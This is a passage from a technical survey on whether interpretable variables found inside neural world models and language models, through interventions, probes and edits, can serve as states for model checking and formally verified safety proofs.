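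The second case, the carried one in Llama 3.1's addition, is harder to dismiss because the hypothesis agrees with the model's ordinary answers and the slightly more flexible map succeeded where rotations had largely failed. But deleting the two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1%. The researchers could also connect the carry to changes in the sum by amounts other than 10, though no method of addition requires such changes.

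Language models can compensate for deleted parts, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof. In the learned coordinates, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that steered the answer, which supports the same conclusion. For real subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned. Llama 3.1 may still have a carry variable that it stores non-linearly, but these results show that a higher score from a more flexible map does not settle whether it does.

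### Several algorithms for one network

Méloux and three colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several parts of it. Geiger and colleagues give an example with the equality task. The first circuit compares each pair of inputs and then compares the two results. The second also compares the first pair, but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and copies it to the output. An invertible translation turns the second circuit into the first, although the second never stores whether the last two inputs match. However, setting a variable in the first circuit can correspond to replacing a rule in the second, and Geiger and colleagues ask whether such operations should count.

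*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that an exact match does not determine where in the network each high-level variable is, because any abstraction of a network can be transferred to an invertible rewriting of that network.

Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a partial remedy in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They test whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying it. To do this, they generate variants of each network that should keep its interpretation, then check whether activations are more alike within one set of variants than between the two sets.

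Researchers wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and built 100 transformers for each program. All 600 transformers were at least 96% accurate. The researchers then compared the sets of transformers built for different programs, on a scale where 1 means that the activations do not distinguish the two sets. Pairs of sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. Activations can therefore distinguish algorithms that behave almost identically. But the measure rests on the assumption that linear comparisons are the right ones, and it does not identify which algorithm a network follows.

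For a proof, it doesn't matter that the match isn't unique. An engineer with two sound abstract models can use whichever raises fewer false alarms.

### Which interventions should count?

Both the code pair (3, 2) and the value v = 1 in the obstacle example come from swaps and never occur in an ordinary run. In 2025, Grant and colleagues called such activations "divergent representations" and distinguished harmless cases from pernicious ones, where the altered activations trigger behaviour that the network would not normally show. *Parasite Features* points out that checking whether swapped activations look normal may not be a sufficient precaution, because a swap can produce activations that occur in ordinary runs, but only on other inputs.

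Limiting the tests to inputs that really occur can instead let a wrong abstraction pass. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* considers a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. An abstraction that names the wrong input still passes, but it makes false predictions if the inputs ever differ. One reader suggested adding the condition x₁ = x₂ to the abstraction. The post's author agreed that this would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the abstraction a good explanation. For a safety proof, correct predictions are enough, as long as the proof also shows that the inputs are equal in every reachable state.

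The reasoning can also be circular. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) imagine two people testing whether A causes B. One sets B to 5, and A changes too, contrary to the model's prediction. The other replies that this was an intervention on both variables. If an action counts as an intervention on B only when everything else behaves as the model predicts, no experiment can refute the model. The paper proves that no interpretation of actions as interventions can avoid this circularity and also meet four intuitive requirements. It then examines five interpretations that avoid the circularity but may violate some of the requirements.

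A researcher who intervenes on a neural network knows exactly which activations changed. But a learned alignment map determines which high-level intervention that change represents, and the map is trained to make the network's results agree with those of the high-level model. If the map is fixed before it is tested on new inputs, it can fail the test, which is another reason to prefer demanding tests of generalisation.

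### What this means for verification

The following inference is original to this report. A proof that the abstract model is sound doesn't require the network to use the variable, as the copying network showed, so none of these objections can invalidate such a proof. The direction found for the carry in Llama 3.1 separates sums with a carry from sums without one, so it could still supply a correct label.

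However, a complex map can increase the computation needed for the proof. A verifier can leave out a transition from s to s′ only if it proves that no latent state z satisfies both α(z) = s and α(f(z, a)) = s′. If α compares the latent state's components along a few directions with thresholds, it adds only linear inequalities. If α contains a neural network, the verifier has to analyse two copies of that network as well as f, because α appears twice in the condition.

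The equality experiment gives a rough idea of the size. Its network had 48 hidden units. The non-linear map had ten layers with a hidden size of 16, or 160 hidden units if each layer has one row of them. A query of this kind would therefore involve 368 units instead of 48. If each unit can be on or off, the number of possible patterns rises from 2⁴⁸ to 2³⁶⁸. Verifiers can exclude most patterns without examining them, so these numbers do not predict running times. Finding out how much slower the proof would be requires measurements on real queries.

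In an extreme case, the map can contain the entire verification problem. Let α label a latent state of the cart "doomed" if the rollout from it, under the fixed controller, ever reaches contact at speed, and "safe" otherwise. A safe state is always followed by another safe state. This two-state model is sound if the checker treats "doomed" as unsafe, and it proves the property for every network that has it. But showing that the initial states are safe requires solving the original problem, because the labels already contain the answer, as the table did in the theorem.

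The extra work can sometimes be avoided. Soundness doesn't require the map that achieved the high score, so an engineer could replace it with a simpler map that gives almost the same labels and prove the transitions for the simpler map. This may produce more false alarms if the new labels lack closure.

The maps in *Parasite Features* are linear and would add almost no computation to a verification query, but a score that comes from an artificial pathway is still no evidence that the variable will stay correct in untested situations. An engineer could spend a long time trying to prove transitions for labels that fail in rare states.

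Verification, unlike explanation, offers a way to compare maps. An engineer can measure the total effort of proving the labels and transitions, then see whether the model checker can prove the property. By that standard, a non-linear map is justified only if it removes enough false alarms to make up for the harder queries.

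## Have usable states been found inside world models?

To compare maps by how much effort a proof takes, we need candidate variables from an actual world model. Most of the interventions described so far were on language models or on small networks built for a single task. In 2026, a few researchers intervened on networks that predict physical motion. Liu and Chen went furthest by editing a latent state once and following the effects through a whole rollout.

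### One edit, twelve steps

Liu and Chen's world model predicts the motion of two colliding discs. It is a recurrent network (one that updates its latent state at each time step) with 496,200 parameters. The latent state has a block of 64 numbers for each disc and another block of 64 for the whole scene.

The researchers wanted to put the network on a different future by changing its latent state once. A typical request was to raise the horizontal velocity of one disc by a given amount at time step 7. They constructed the edits as follows:

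1. They ran the network twice on the same history, once with the true observation at step 7 and once with an observation in which one velocity component had a different value. The difference between the two latent states is the change that the network itself makes when the velocity changes.
2. From 1,024 such differences, they computed the r directions that account for most of the change.
3. They fitted a linear map with a constant term that predicts the r coefficients from the discs' positions and velocities and the requested change. With this map, they could construct an edit without running the network on the altered observation.
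4. In new situations, they added the predicted combination of directions to the latent state once. The network then ran for 12 steps without observations or further edits.

The rollout had to match the simulator's trajectory after the same change of velocity. Edits with one or two directions failed. Edits with four directions succeeded in at least two of three networks, the standard the researchers had set in advance. They then applied the same procedure, unchanged, to three newly trained networks. In two of these, between 87% and 100% of the test cases met all the criteria. The third reached 97% in cases with a collision but failed in cases without contact, where it reached 71%. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks.

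These edits are not interchange interventions, because they don't copy activations from another run. There is also no high-level model with a few discrete values to compare the network with. The test is more demanding than an interchange score in one respect, because the network has to continue the altered future for 12 steps instead of giving one changed answer.

The four directions also worked in about 90% of cases where both velocity components of a disc had to change at once, although the map had learned only from single changes. When shown an observation with both components altered, Liu and Chen's networks predicted the outcome acceptably in 88% of cases, even when trained only on unaltered trajectories. Adding trajectories with single and double changes to the training data raised this to 96% and cut the typical error at the end of the rollout from 0.179 to 0.050. The 88% result is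 better than *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) might suggest, since it argues that a model which learns only from observed transitions can pick up correlations without learning what would happen under other actions.

Liu and Chen could not show that their position edits moved a disc. They tried to shift it by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 units, in an arena where its centre can move across 9.5 units. The edited rollouts met the accuracy criterion in all three networks, but so did rollouts with no edit and rollouts with a random edit of the same size, so meeting the criterion was no evidence that the edit had worked. The criterion may have been too lenient for such small shifts. Liu and Chen conclude only that this edit failed their controls, not that the network lacks position information or that no position edit could succeed.

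This gap matters for safety properties because the cart's most important variable, its distance from the wall, is a position. The copying network showed that a variable can support a proof even if editing it has no effect, so the failed edits don't rule out positions as coarse variables. But we lack the evidence from interventions that would lead us to expect positions to stay accurate in untested situations.

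### Where the edit goes

In the same study, Liu and Chen approximated one step of the network by a linear map and found that only 1.6% to 2.8% of the effect of the four directions stayed within them. A month later, in *Compact but Moving*, they tracked the edits themselves. At every step, they subtracted the latent state of the unedited rollout from that of the edited one to see what the edit had become. They then measured what share of the difference's squared length lay in a given four-dimensional subspace.

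After one step, the original subspace contained between 0.8% and 13.7% of the edit, depending on the network, and after 12 steps it contained between 1.4% and 10.6%. Four directions chosen at random from 192 would contain about 2% on average, so in some networks the original subspace contained no more of the edit than would be expected by chance.

However, most of the edit stayed within a four-dimensional subspace of the 192 dimensions, and this subspace changed at each step. The Jacobian at a latent state is a matrix that describes how small changes to that state alter the next one. Multiplying the four original directions by the Jacobians of successive steps along the unedited rollout gives the four directions that span the subspace at each step. The subspace contained 86.9% to 97.4% of the edit after one step and 87.8% to 98.3% after 12.

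The moving subspace also contained the part of the edit that affected later predictions. The researchers restarted the network at later steps, replacing the actual edit with the one that the Jacobians predicted. In nine networks, this typically preserved between 74% and 103% of the original edit's improvement. Values above 100% mean that the restarted rollout came closer to the intended future than the original edit did. They found the same pattern in a network of similar size that had a different recurrent design, a latent state of 384 numbers and edits along six directions. For that network, though, they computed the edits from the altered observation instead of predicting them from the request.

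None of this provides four variables that a model checker could track. The moving subspace is different for every rollout, and computing it requires the full latent state. The linear description is also reliable only for small changes. When the researchers used it to predict how a full-sized edit would change the next eight steps, the typical error ranged from 0.19 to 1.16, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

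### What would settle whether a small closed state exists?

*Compact but Moving* states that these experiments neither establish nor rule out a small closed state. An edit that leaves its subspace within one step is not evidence against closure, as a system with two numbers shows.

Suppose a latent state stores a disc's velocity, v, and ten times its position, p. If a time step lasts 0.25 units, the next p is p + 2.5v, and v stays the same. The pair is closed because the present p and v determine the next ones. If we add 1 to v, the edited rollout differs from the original one step later by 2.5 in p and 1 in v, so only 1/(2.5² + 1²), or about 14%, of the difference's squared length still lies along v. The Jacobian predicts the new direction exactly, so the moving subspace contains the whole edit. This resembles what Chen and Liu observed, even though the system has a closed state of two numbers.

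Suppose the update also adds to p a complicated function of 190 other numbers, which neither p nor v influences. This term is the same in the edited and unedited rollouts, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and all the percentages stay the same. But p and v are no longer closed, because the next p now depends on the other numbers. Comparing edited and unedited rollouts therefore cannot distinguish this system from the original one.

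The four directions are also unlikely to give a closed state because the edits changed velocities, and velocities alone don't determine when two discs collide. A closed state would also need positions, just as CartPole needs both positions and velocities.

A test of closure must therefore examine the variables' values, not the differences between two rollouts. Liu and Chen's network has a decoder that turns each latent state into the eight physical coordinates, which are obvious candidates for these variables. Both ways of refuting closure described earlier apply to them. One compares reachable latent states that share the same coordinates, and the other replaces the rest of the latent state while holding the coordinates fixed. The second resembles dynamic causal consistency, a criterion that Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues proposed in 2024. As Méloux and colleagues describe it, interventions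 on the explanation must correctly predict the network's internal states at the next step.

Two further checks are possible:

- Train one model to predict the next coordinates from the present eight, and another to predict them from all 192 numbers. If the second is clearly better, the eight leave something out.
- Let a model with only eight numbers run on its own predictions for 12 steps, without consulting the network again, and compare the two rollouts.

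The eight coordinates might not form a closed state even if the network has learned the physics well. The network receives noisy observations, and no physical data for the two steps before the edit, so it may also store how uncertain its estimates are. Liu and Chen note that a closed state may have to include such information. Even if the eight coordinates do form a closed state, an engineer must still reduce each one to a few values, which can destroy closure.

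### Physical variables in larger models

Researchers have found physical quantities in larger and more varied world models, but nobody has followed an edit to one of these quantities through a long rollout. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studies two networks that learn to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. One, IRIS, turns each image into 16 symbols from a list of 512 and uses a transformer to predict the next symbols. The other, DIAMOND, generates images by gradually removing noise.

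Zhang trained linear probes on 10,000 frames per game. In Breakout, the best probe on IRIS explained 85% of the variance in the ball's horizontal position and 58% in its vertical position. Probes on IRIS also recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, but so did probes on the raw pixels, so we learn little about the network from those two results. In Pong, where the scene is simpler, probes on both networks explained at least 95% of the variance in the ball's position.

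Model checking IRIS requires coarse variables just as it would with a continuous latent space, even though IRIS represents each image as 16 discrete symbols. Each symbol has 512 possible values, which allows about 2 × 10⁴³ different images, and a single image doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

Zhang also shifted the activations in one layer of IRIS along the probe directions and measured how much the probabilities of the next symbols changed. Larger shifts caused larger changes, with correlations of about 0.97. This is weak evidence for a causal variable, because shifts in arbitrary directions might well do the same, and the measurement can't establish whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place. The experiment also didn't test effects beyond the next symbols.

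In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), Joseph, Garrido and colleagues studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, video encoders that turn a clip into activations other programs can use. They decoded a ball's speed, acceleration and direction of motion, and whether a clip showed a physically impossible event, such as an object vanishing. Direction and impossibility became decodable about a third of the way through the network.

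The direction of motion was difficult to change. When the researchers steered along a single probe direction, the decoded direction of motion stayed more than 80° from the target. They got within 0.5° of the target only by adjusting all the probe directions they had found. Decoding had already suggested that the direction of motion occupies 40 to 50 dimensions. They conclude that these encoders don't use compact, reusable state variables like those of a physics engine.

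This makes a small causal abstraction less likely, but doesn't exclude one. Redundant copies make a variable easy to read but hard to change. An abstraction map only has to read the direction, which may take just a few dimensions, whereas a proof about the next step has to account for every copy the network uses. Joseph and colleagues judged their edits by the direction a probe decoded afterwards, and did not test whether the edited encoder activations changed the predicted future.

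*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports much easier steering. A linear probe at layer 5 of the encoder VideoMAE-base distinguished possible from impossible clips with 70% accuracy. Adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the activations pushed the probe's predicted probability of "impossible" to 0 or 1. But adding a multiple of a linear probe's weight vector to its input always shifts its score, so the layer 5 result would occur whether or not the network uses that direction.

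Alam also found that edits in later layers had no effect and concluded that the representation is localised at or before layer 5. This doesn't follow, because the effects were measured at layer 5, which the network computes before any edit in layer 6 or later. The results show only that edits in layers 0 to 4 carried through to layer 5, partly in the intended direction. They don't test a rollout, because VideoMAE-base doesn't predict later states from earlier ones here.

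Video generators produce a future that researchers can inspect. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied three diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many passes until a video appears. Probes on the internal activations of one of them, WAN-1.3B, distinguished plausible from implausible clips with 81% accuracy, compared with 71% for one version of V-JEPA 2. To find which parts of a network matter, they added noise to the output of one block at a time and scored the finished video with their probes. This can identify an important block but doesn't set any variable to a chosen value. Each pass of a diffusion model also revises the whole clip, so the passes are not time steps of the scene, and a model checker would need a different way to divide the computation into transitions.

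*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested later dynamics thoroughly but did not edit any internal variable. It compared the future latent states a world model reached by running on its own predictions with those obtained by encoding what actually happened after the same actions. The tests covered three well-known designs, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole). None modelled the dynamics faithfully, and DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their latent predictions were poor. In CartPole, predictions from images departed from the true motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

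Such errors are differences between the network and the world. They don't prevent a sound abstraction of the network, but they affect the choice of coarse variables. Probes recovered positions with errors of 0% to 7% of a random baseline in most conditions, while velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22%. CartPole predictions were also worst at high velocities. A label such as "fast" would therefore be least reliable in the states that matter most for a safety check.

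Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also show why probes can't reveal bad dynamics. They took the exact state of a simulated cart as the latent state and added noise to the transitions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, while rollouts and rewards deteriorated.

| Study | Quantities decoded | What the researchers changed | Test of later dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Chen | positions and velocities, by the network's own decoder | four directions, to alter velocities | 12-step rollout |
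| Zhang | ball, paddles, score | one layer of IRIS, along probe directions | none beyond the next symbols |
| Joseph and colleagues | speed, acceleration, direction, plausibility | up to dozens of probe directions | none |
| Alam | plausibility | one direction, in single layers | none |
| Esmati and colleagues | plausibility, some physical parameters | whole blocks, with noise | finished video, but no chosen variable |
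| Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider | positions and velocities | no internal variable | long rollouts without edits |

The evidence in the table is also generally weaker for larger networks. The only network with a tested edit over many steps has about half a million parameters. WAN-1.3B has about 2,600 times as many, and the other two generators in the study, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, each have about 4,000 times as many. Esmati and colleagues name Sora, Veo and Cosmos as today's leading systems but did not test them.

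The number of activations also grows. For a 16-frame clip, a single layer of VideoMAE-base contains 1,568 vectors of 768 numbers, or about 1.2 million numbers, compared with 192 in Liu and Chen's latent state. Liu and Chen list as open questions whether the number of directions needed for an edit grows in the same way, and what effects more objects and richer physics would have.

### Board games and street maps

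Researchers first looked for states inside predictive networks in simpler worlds, where the correct state is known exactly. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The network was never given the rules or a picture of the board, but probes could recover the board from its activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when the researchers edited this internal representation of the board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

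The original probes were non-linear, which left open whether the probe or the network had worked out the board. Nanda and colleagues answered this later in 2023 by showing that linear probes and linear edits also work if they describe each disc as belonging to the player or the opponent instead of as black or white. A re-analysis in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows how much this choice matters by comparing the probes with a baseline that uses where players have placed discs but ignores later colour changes. A linear probe for black and white is 74.5% accurate, which is worse than the baseline, while one for "mine" and "theirs" is 98.6% accurate and recovers 92% of what the baseline misses.

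The result also holds for other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven types of language model on Othello moves and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards.

Othello-GPT comes close to providing states that a model checker could use. Its variables take three values per square, researchers validated them by intervention, and under the rules of Othello, the board and the player to move determine what can happen next. But the rules don't guarantee the same for the network, which computes each prediction from the entire list of moves and so has no single latent vector that it updates from one move to the next. In the editing experiments, the researchers also examined only the next move.

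The network also occasionally predicts illegal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports over 99% accuracy on legal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) finds that the probability the network assigns to illegal moves grows during a game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. An abstract model with only Othello's legal transitions would therefore be unsound for this network, however well the board variables pass their tests. Cao and colleagues can decode from the activations whether a move is illegal, but they leave the cause of illegal moves to later work.

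*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can predict well even when its state is far from coherent. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, whose street network has 4,580 intersections. The predicted next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time, and the activations seemed to encode the current location. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the transformers' routes, it contained impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers. The transformers also failed to plan routes reliably when the researchers forced detours.

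Vafa and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. When the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. When most states allow the same next steps, single-step accuracy gives little evidence about whether a model tracks the state.

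They therefore propose two tests that look further ahead. In the compression test, the model must allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same true state. In the distinction test, it must allow different continuations after sequences that lead to different states, as the true rules prescribe. The compression test is closely related to closure. If two routes end at the same intersection and the transformer then permits different onward routes, the intersection alone doesn't determine the transformer's behaviour, even if a probe can read the intersection perfectly.

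Results from networks trained on Othello are mixed. The network trained on randomly generated games treats identical boards alike. Cao and colleagues recount that a version trained on championship games does not, and that replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes it produce mostly invalid games. The coherence of the internal state thus depends on the training data, and a controller that takes unusual actions could expose the same weakness in a world model.

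### Has anyone passed such variables to a model checker?

Four searches of arXiv found no study that validated variables inside a world model by intervention and then used them as the states of a model checker. The closest work does only part of this. The searches did not cover the wider web, so a study that does both may exist elsewhere.

Among verification researchers, Reed and colleagues come closest to finding usable states inside a world model. Their chain of steps from a learned latent space to a verdict is complete and sound, and they translate the abstract states that satisfy the specification back into states of the original system. But these abstract states are cells of a compressed space they trained for this purpose, and no intervention shows that the cells correspond to variables that an existing world model uses.

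*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a Markov chain (a transition system with probabilities) from an existing sequence model without using the network's internal variables. The method follows the model's token probabilities forward, discards unlikely continuations and passes the resulting chain to the model checker PRISM. A theorem bounds the error from the discarded part. The paper cites work by Weiss and colleagues, who extracted finite automata from recurrent networks through systematic queries about their behaviour.

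Of the networks described here, Liu and Chen's looks like the easiest one on which to combine causal abstraction with formal verification. It is small and deterministic, its decoder supplies the physical coordinates, and a property such as "the discs never overlap" would be simple to state. An engineer would still have to choose coarse values for distance and velocity, then prove which values can follow each combination, for every latent state with that combination.

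## Can the match between network and abstraction be proved?

Neural network verifiers can prove statements about every point in a continuous region. An engineer needs such a proof to justify leaving a transition out of an abstract model. Researchers have used verifiers in this way on small networks and on single parts of large ones, but only over regions much smaller than the set of all latent states that share a label such as (near, fast).

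### How a verifier covers a whole region

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a verification query as a network, a region of inputs and a set of unwanted outputs. The verifier searches the region for an input that leads to an unwanted output. It finds one, proves that none exists, or reaches its time limit without an answer.

Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1, computes two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and outputs their sum. A verifier has to determine whether the output can exceed 1.5. It first calculates that each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't settle the question. This bound is loose because it allows both units to be 1 at once, which never happens. The verifier therefore splits the input range at x = 0. The second unit is 0 in the right half, and the first unit is 0 in the left half.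 The sum is at most 1 in both halves, so the output can't exceed 1.5.

Two short calculations cover infinitely many inputs here, but a larger network can need far more calculations. Each unit that may be on or off within the region can double the number of cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) notes that the verification problem is NP-complete even in simple cases, so no known method solves every instance quickly. In the worst case, verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

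Verifiers can avoid many splits by using relations between the numbers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three attention weights, which set how much each word counts in a transformer's calculation. The first lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. These ranges alone allow the first two to be equal, but attention weights must add up to 1. Since the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second can't exceed 0.3, so the first is larger than the second by at least 0.2.

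### The cart as 72 queries

For the cart, a possible transition from s to s′ under action a becomes the query:

Is there a latent state z in R̂ with α(z) = s and α(f(z, a)) = s′?

Here R̂ is a set that certainly contains every latent state a rollout can reach. The 72 possible transitions give 72 queries.

If the verifier refutes a query, the engineer removes that transition from the model. The transition stays if the verifier finds a suitable z or runs out of time, so a short time limit can make the model less precise but never unsound.

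If the verifier refutes 60 queries and leaves exactly one next state for each state and action, it has also proved closure. Fewer refutations may be enough, because the cart's controller chooses only one action in each state, which leaves 36 queries. For the property "never in contact while fast", five refutations can be enough, one for each of the other five states, to show that the controller's action there cannot lead to (contact, fast).

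The query that starts from (near, fast) is likely to be the hardest of the five. If R̂ contains the unreachable latent states in which a fast cart is one step from the wall, more computing time won't help, because the network's next state from them is a crash. The engineer then has to exclude those latent states from R̂ or divide "near" into zones.

### Why the set of latent states needs its own proof

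If a rollout leaves R̂, the queries no longer cover it, and the network may then take a step that the model lacks. Two conditions rule this out:

- R̂ contains every latent state in Z₀.
- For every z in R̂ and every permitted action a, f(z, a) is also in R̂.

A rollout then starts inside R̂ and stays there. A verifier can check that no step from inside R̂ leaves it by treating everything outside R̂ as an unwanted output.

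Setting R̂ to the range of each activation in sampled rollouts isn't enough, because the rare latent states that lead to a crash may fall outside that range.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, encountered this problem with language models. They studied interpretable networks used as stand-ins for parts of a language model, such as sparse autoencoders. They bounded the largest difference between the stand-in and the part it represents, over a region of activations around a given sentence. A verifier gave the upper bound, and a search for bad cases gave the lower one. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the verifier's loose estimates alone don't explain the growing difference.

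These bounds hold throughout each region, but a region may not contain every activation that rewordings of the sentence can produce. Ladner and Althoff wanted regions that did, but computing such a region through many layers gives a set too large to be useful, so they enclosed the activations from sampled rewordings instead. To cover the rest, they propose proving, block by block, that everything one block can output lies in the region assumed for the next. So far the regions are too small for this, by a factor of about five for the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2.

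A world model makes the task simpler in one respect because it applies the same update function at every step. The engineer needs only one region that the function maps into itself, not a chain of different regions. Some designs provide such a region automatically. Layer normalization, a common operation in transformers, rescales a vector of d numbers so that their mean is 0 and their mean square is 1. Zhang and colleagues point out that none of the numbers can then exceed √(d − 1) in size, whatever the input. For a latent state of 192 numbers, the limit is about 13.8, before any learned rescaling.

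If every update ended with this operation, the resulting box would be a proved superset, but it would also contain a vast number of latent states that no rollout reaches. These states could make many transitions impossible to refute. A tighter region would cause fewer false alarms, but it would be harder to prove that no step leaves it.

### Circuits that agree across a region

Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to compare a network with a simplified version of itself called a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that should be enough to reproduce its output. To find a circuit, they started with the whole network and tried removing one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the circuit still agreed with the network.

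Researchers usually check whether a network and a circuit agree by running both on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead joined the two into one larger network with a shared input, setting every removed part to zero in the circuit's half. They then used the verifier to check whether the two outputs could differ by more than a fixed tolerance for any input in a region. In their experiments, each region contained every image that differed from one of three given images by no more than a small amount at each pixel.

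The experiments used networks that recognize handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and one that helps steer a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). All the circuits from the verified search agreed with the network across the whole region, and the table shows how many of the circuits accepted on the basis of samples did too.

| Network | Removable parts | Sampled circuits that held | Sampled search | Verified search | Average circuit size, sampled and verified |
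|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 612 s | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 and 19.2 |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 991 s | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 and 6.8 |

The verified circuits are only slightly larger, so the main drawback of the guarantee is the computing time it requires. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier timed out at 45 seconds per query.

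Setting the removed parts to zero is somewhat arbitrary, since they may never be zero in normal operation. In a second set of experiments, the removed parts could take any values that the full network gives them on some input in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zeros or average values passed this test. All the circuits found by the verified search passed again, and the search took 176 to 5,409 seconds.

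Interpretations of attention can be just as fragile. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that attend to an earlier copy of a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 prompts, allowing every number in the input's internal representation to change by up to 0.0005. They certified that one head's main target stayed the same on all 60 prompts, but they could certify this for the other head on only one prompt. Without these changes, the second head attended to the expected word on 36 of the 60 prompts.

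A circuit still computes with real numbers and has no finite list of states, so it is not a set of coarse variables. The proof also concerns a single output, not which state can follow which. A circuit could still help indirectly. If a verifier proved that a small circuit predicts the cart's next distance and speed to within a tolerance δ everywhere in R̂, an engineer could run the transition queries on the circuit, with the boundaries between labels widened by δ, and each query would involve fewer units.

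### How an explanation shortens a proof

Verifiers usually start from a network's weights, without any account of how the network solves its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated whether such an account makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average. Proving one network's accuracy by running it on every input takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

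The networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. One proof uses only part of this explanation. It shows that a network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last one and at most one other. This cuts the work by a factor of roughly four million, to about 2²⁵ operations, and still guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

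Shorter proofs that relied on the whole explanation needed about 2²¹ operations. Their guarantees fell to at most 70%, because the explanation did not match the networks exactly and each proof had to assume the worst case for the difference.

Unlike an interchange score, these guarantees cover every possible input, but a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy doesn't establish soundness. The proof shows that the answer is right for some inputs and counts the others as wrong. An engineer could treat a world model similarly by adding transitions for every latent state the proof leaves unresolved. The result would be sound, but its usefulness would depend on where those transitions led.

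Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and works in three steps:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, it calculates by how much the idealized network prefers the right answer to any other.
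3. It bounds the difference between the idealized network and the real one. If the difference is too small to overturn the preference, the real network must be right.

The program ran three times as fast as testing every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee.

Wu and colleagues also required the program to return a valid bound when the explanation is false. Otherwise someone could obtain a high guarantee by supplying an explanation that asserts it. The transition queries are protected in the same way, because a poor abstraction map leaves queries unresolved instead of producing false proofs. The map can therefore come from distributed alignment search, a human guess or another AI system.

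Palumbo and colleagues used their axioms to test a network that does modular addition. The original explanation of such networks treated one layer as a black box. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later explained that layer as a way of approximating an integral. According to Wu and colleagues, this makes it possible to bound the network's error in linear time.

### The unexplained remainder

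Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained parts can ruin a proof. In their networks, attention depends on a product of several matrices, which a very simple matrix approximates well. When they approximated each factor separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

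*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to generate such proofs automatically. A crosscoder is a learned dictionary that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error so far by the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, then adds the layer's own error. With present crosscoders, the resulting bound is vacuous for a whole model but informative within a single layer of one common type.

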